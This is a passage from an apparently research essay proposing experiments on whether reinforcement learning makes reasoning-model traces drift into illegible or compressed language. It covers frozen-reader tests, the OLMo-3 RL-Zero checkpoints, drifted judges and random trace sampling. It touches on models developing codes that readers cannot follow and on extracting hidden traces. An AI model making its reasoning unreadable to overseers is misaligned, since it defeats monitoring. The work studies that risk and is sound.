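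The remedy claim can be tested by having a separate reader answer the new problems. It predicts less drift when that reader is frozen than when it trains alongside the writer. A developer would also need to compare the frozen reader with ordinary training, in which the model reads its own traces. Suppose names have a consistent wrong meaning 20% of the time with a reader that also trains, 5% with a frozen reader, and 5% when the model reads its own traces. Freezing the reader would then only remove the drift caused by adding a second trained model. If the last figure were 15%, a frozen reader would improve on ordinary training. The possibility claim is compatible with any of these results, and the default claim is compatible with low drift with a frozen reader if freezing the reader prevents the drift.

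Conditions with a length penalty need a different baseline, because any shortened trace leaves something out. Researchers could prompt the starting model to write equally short traces and test how well the outside reader follows each model's traces. If the trained model's traces were harder to follow at the same length and accuracy, that would suggest the model had developed a compressed code.

### Published work that fills part of the design

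No published experiment covers the whole design, but several cover parts of it.

| Part of the design | Nearest published work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained start | Puduppully and colleagues | The models learned from worked solutions, without a reward |
| Amount of pretraining | Bansal and colleagues | No measure of legibility |
| Novelty | Sullivan and Koller | No legibility score for the base models |
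| Cost of length | The SPAR project on legibility | Small models and an unstable reward |
| Reader | Lazaridou and colleagues | No condition in which the writer reads its own messages |

The design should also keep supervised fine-tuning out of the main runs. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained checkpoint, the model also solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the supervised stage could therefore remove the novelty the experiment is meant to test.

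Some of the measurements could begin without new training. The Allen Institute for AI has released the OLMo-3 RL-Zero models, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model of 7 billion parameters. The model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists versions for mathematics, code, instruction following, general tasks and a mixture of these, and describes them as experimental models for research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

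Ai2 also trained Think models from the same base, but put them through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before RLVR. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference training taught them to favour responses by Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, over those of a much smaller Qwen3 model. Comparing RL-Zero with Think would therefore show how traces differ with and without this inherited material, though the two also differ in their reinforcement-learning data. Researchers would still have to search the base model's pretraining data for reasoning written by other models.

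The launch post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs as released, although the RL-Zero model card marks the logs as "coming soon". Kou and colleagues have already used such checkpoints to track the word "wait". Researchers could use the same checkpoints to look for other words whose use changes, then apply the swap and paraphrase tests to those words.

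### Evidence from the largest models

A large commercial model usually comes from a single full training run, so studying one cannot replace the controlled experiment. But testing whether the results hold at that scale requires large models, and developers could make the evidence from these models much more useful in three ways.

One experiment would require giving researchers checkpoints from before safety training, because a final model such as o3 reflects both that stage and the earlier reinforcement learning. Researchers would also need the model from which reinforcement learning started and several checkpoints in between. If the starting model already used "scoreboard" to refer to graders, later checkpoints would have inherited that usage from it.

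Developers could also disclose all training that affected the traces. This includes direct rewards and penalties, filters, preference data, imitation of selected traces, and accidental exposure to graders. Without a full list, both sides in the dispute over undisclosed training can explain away any traces they see.

The third step is to publish random samples of traces. Selected excerpts can support the claim that drift is possible, but they cannot show how common it is. If none of 300 randomly chosen traces contained a garbled passage, the share of such traces overall would probably be below 1%. The samples should cover problems of different difficulty, since Jose found more illegible text on harder questions. Outsiders can sometimes get around a developer's restrictions on access to traces. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Panfilov and colleagues, who extracted hidden traces from proprietary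 models and also found text that people could not read.

Even a random sample can mislead if the judge has drifted too. A model trained on strange traces may give them high legibility scores. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their three reader models have probably drifted from human language. They averaged the readers' results, reasoning that three models were very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. This is reasonable if the models developed independently, but less so if they learned from the same model-written text. Human judgments of a random subset would be a useful check. So would a reader trained only on text from before reasoning models existed, though it would be weak and might fail on difficult content as well as on strange language.

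Faults in how a provider runs a model can also look like drift, as they did in the R1 experiment that nostalgebraist repeated in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. Researchers should therefore run the model themselves or use at least two providers, and publish the sampling settings with the traces.

Inheritance also makes cases hard to count, because models that learned from the same traces are not independent evidence. A survey of many models could therefore greatly overstate the evidence for either side if there are no records of whose traces each model learned from.
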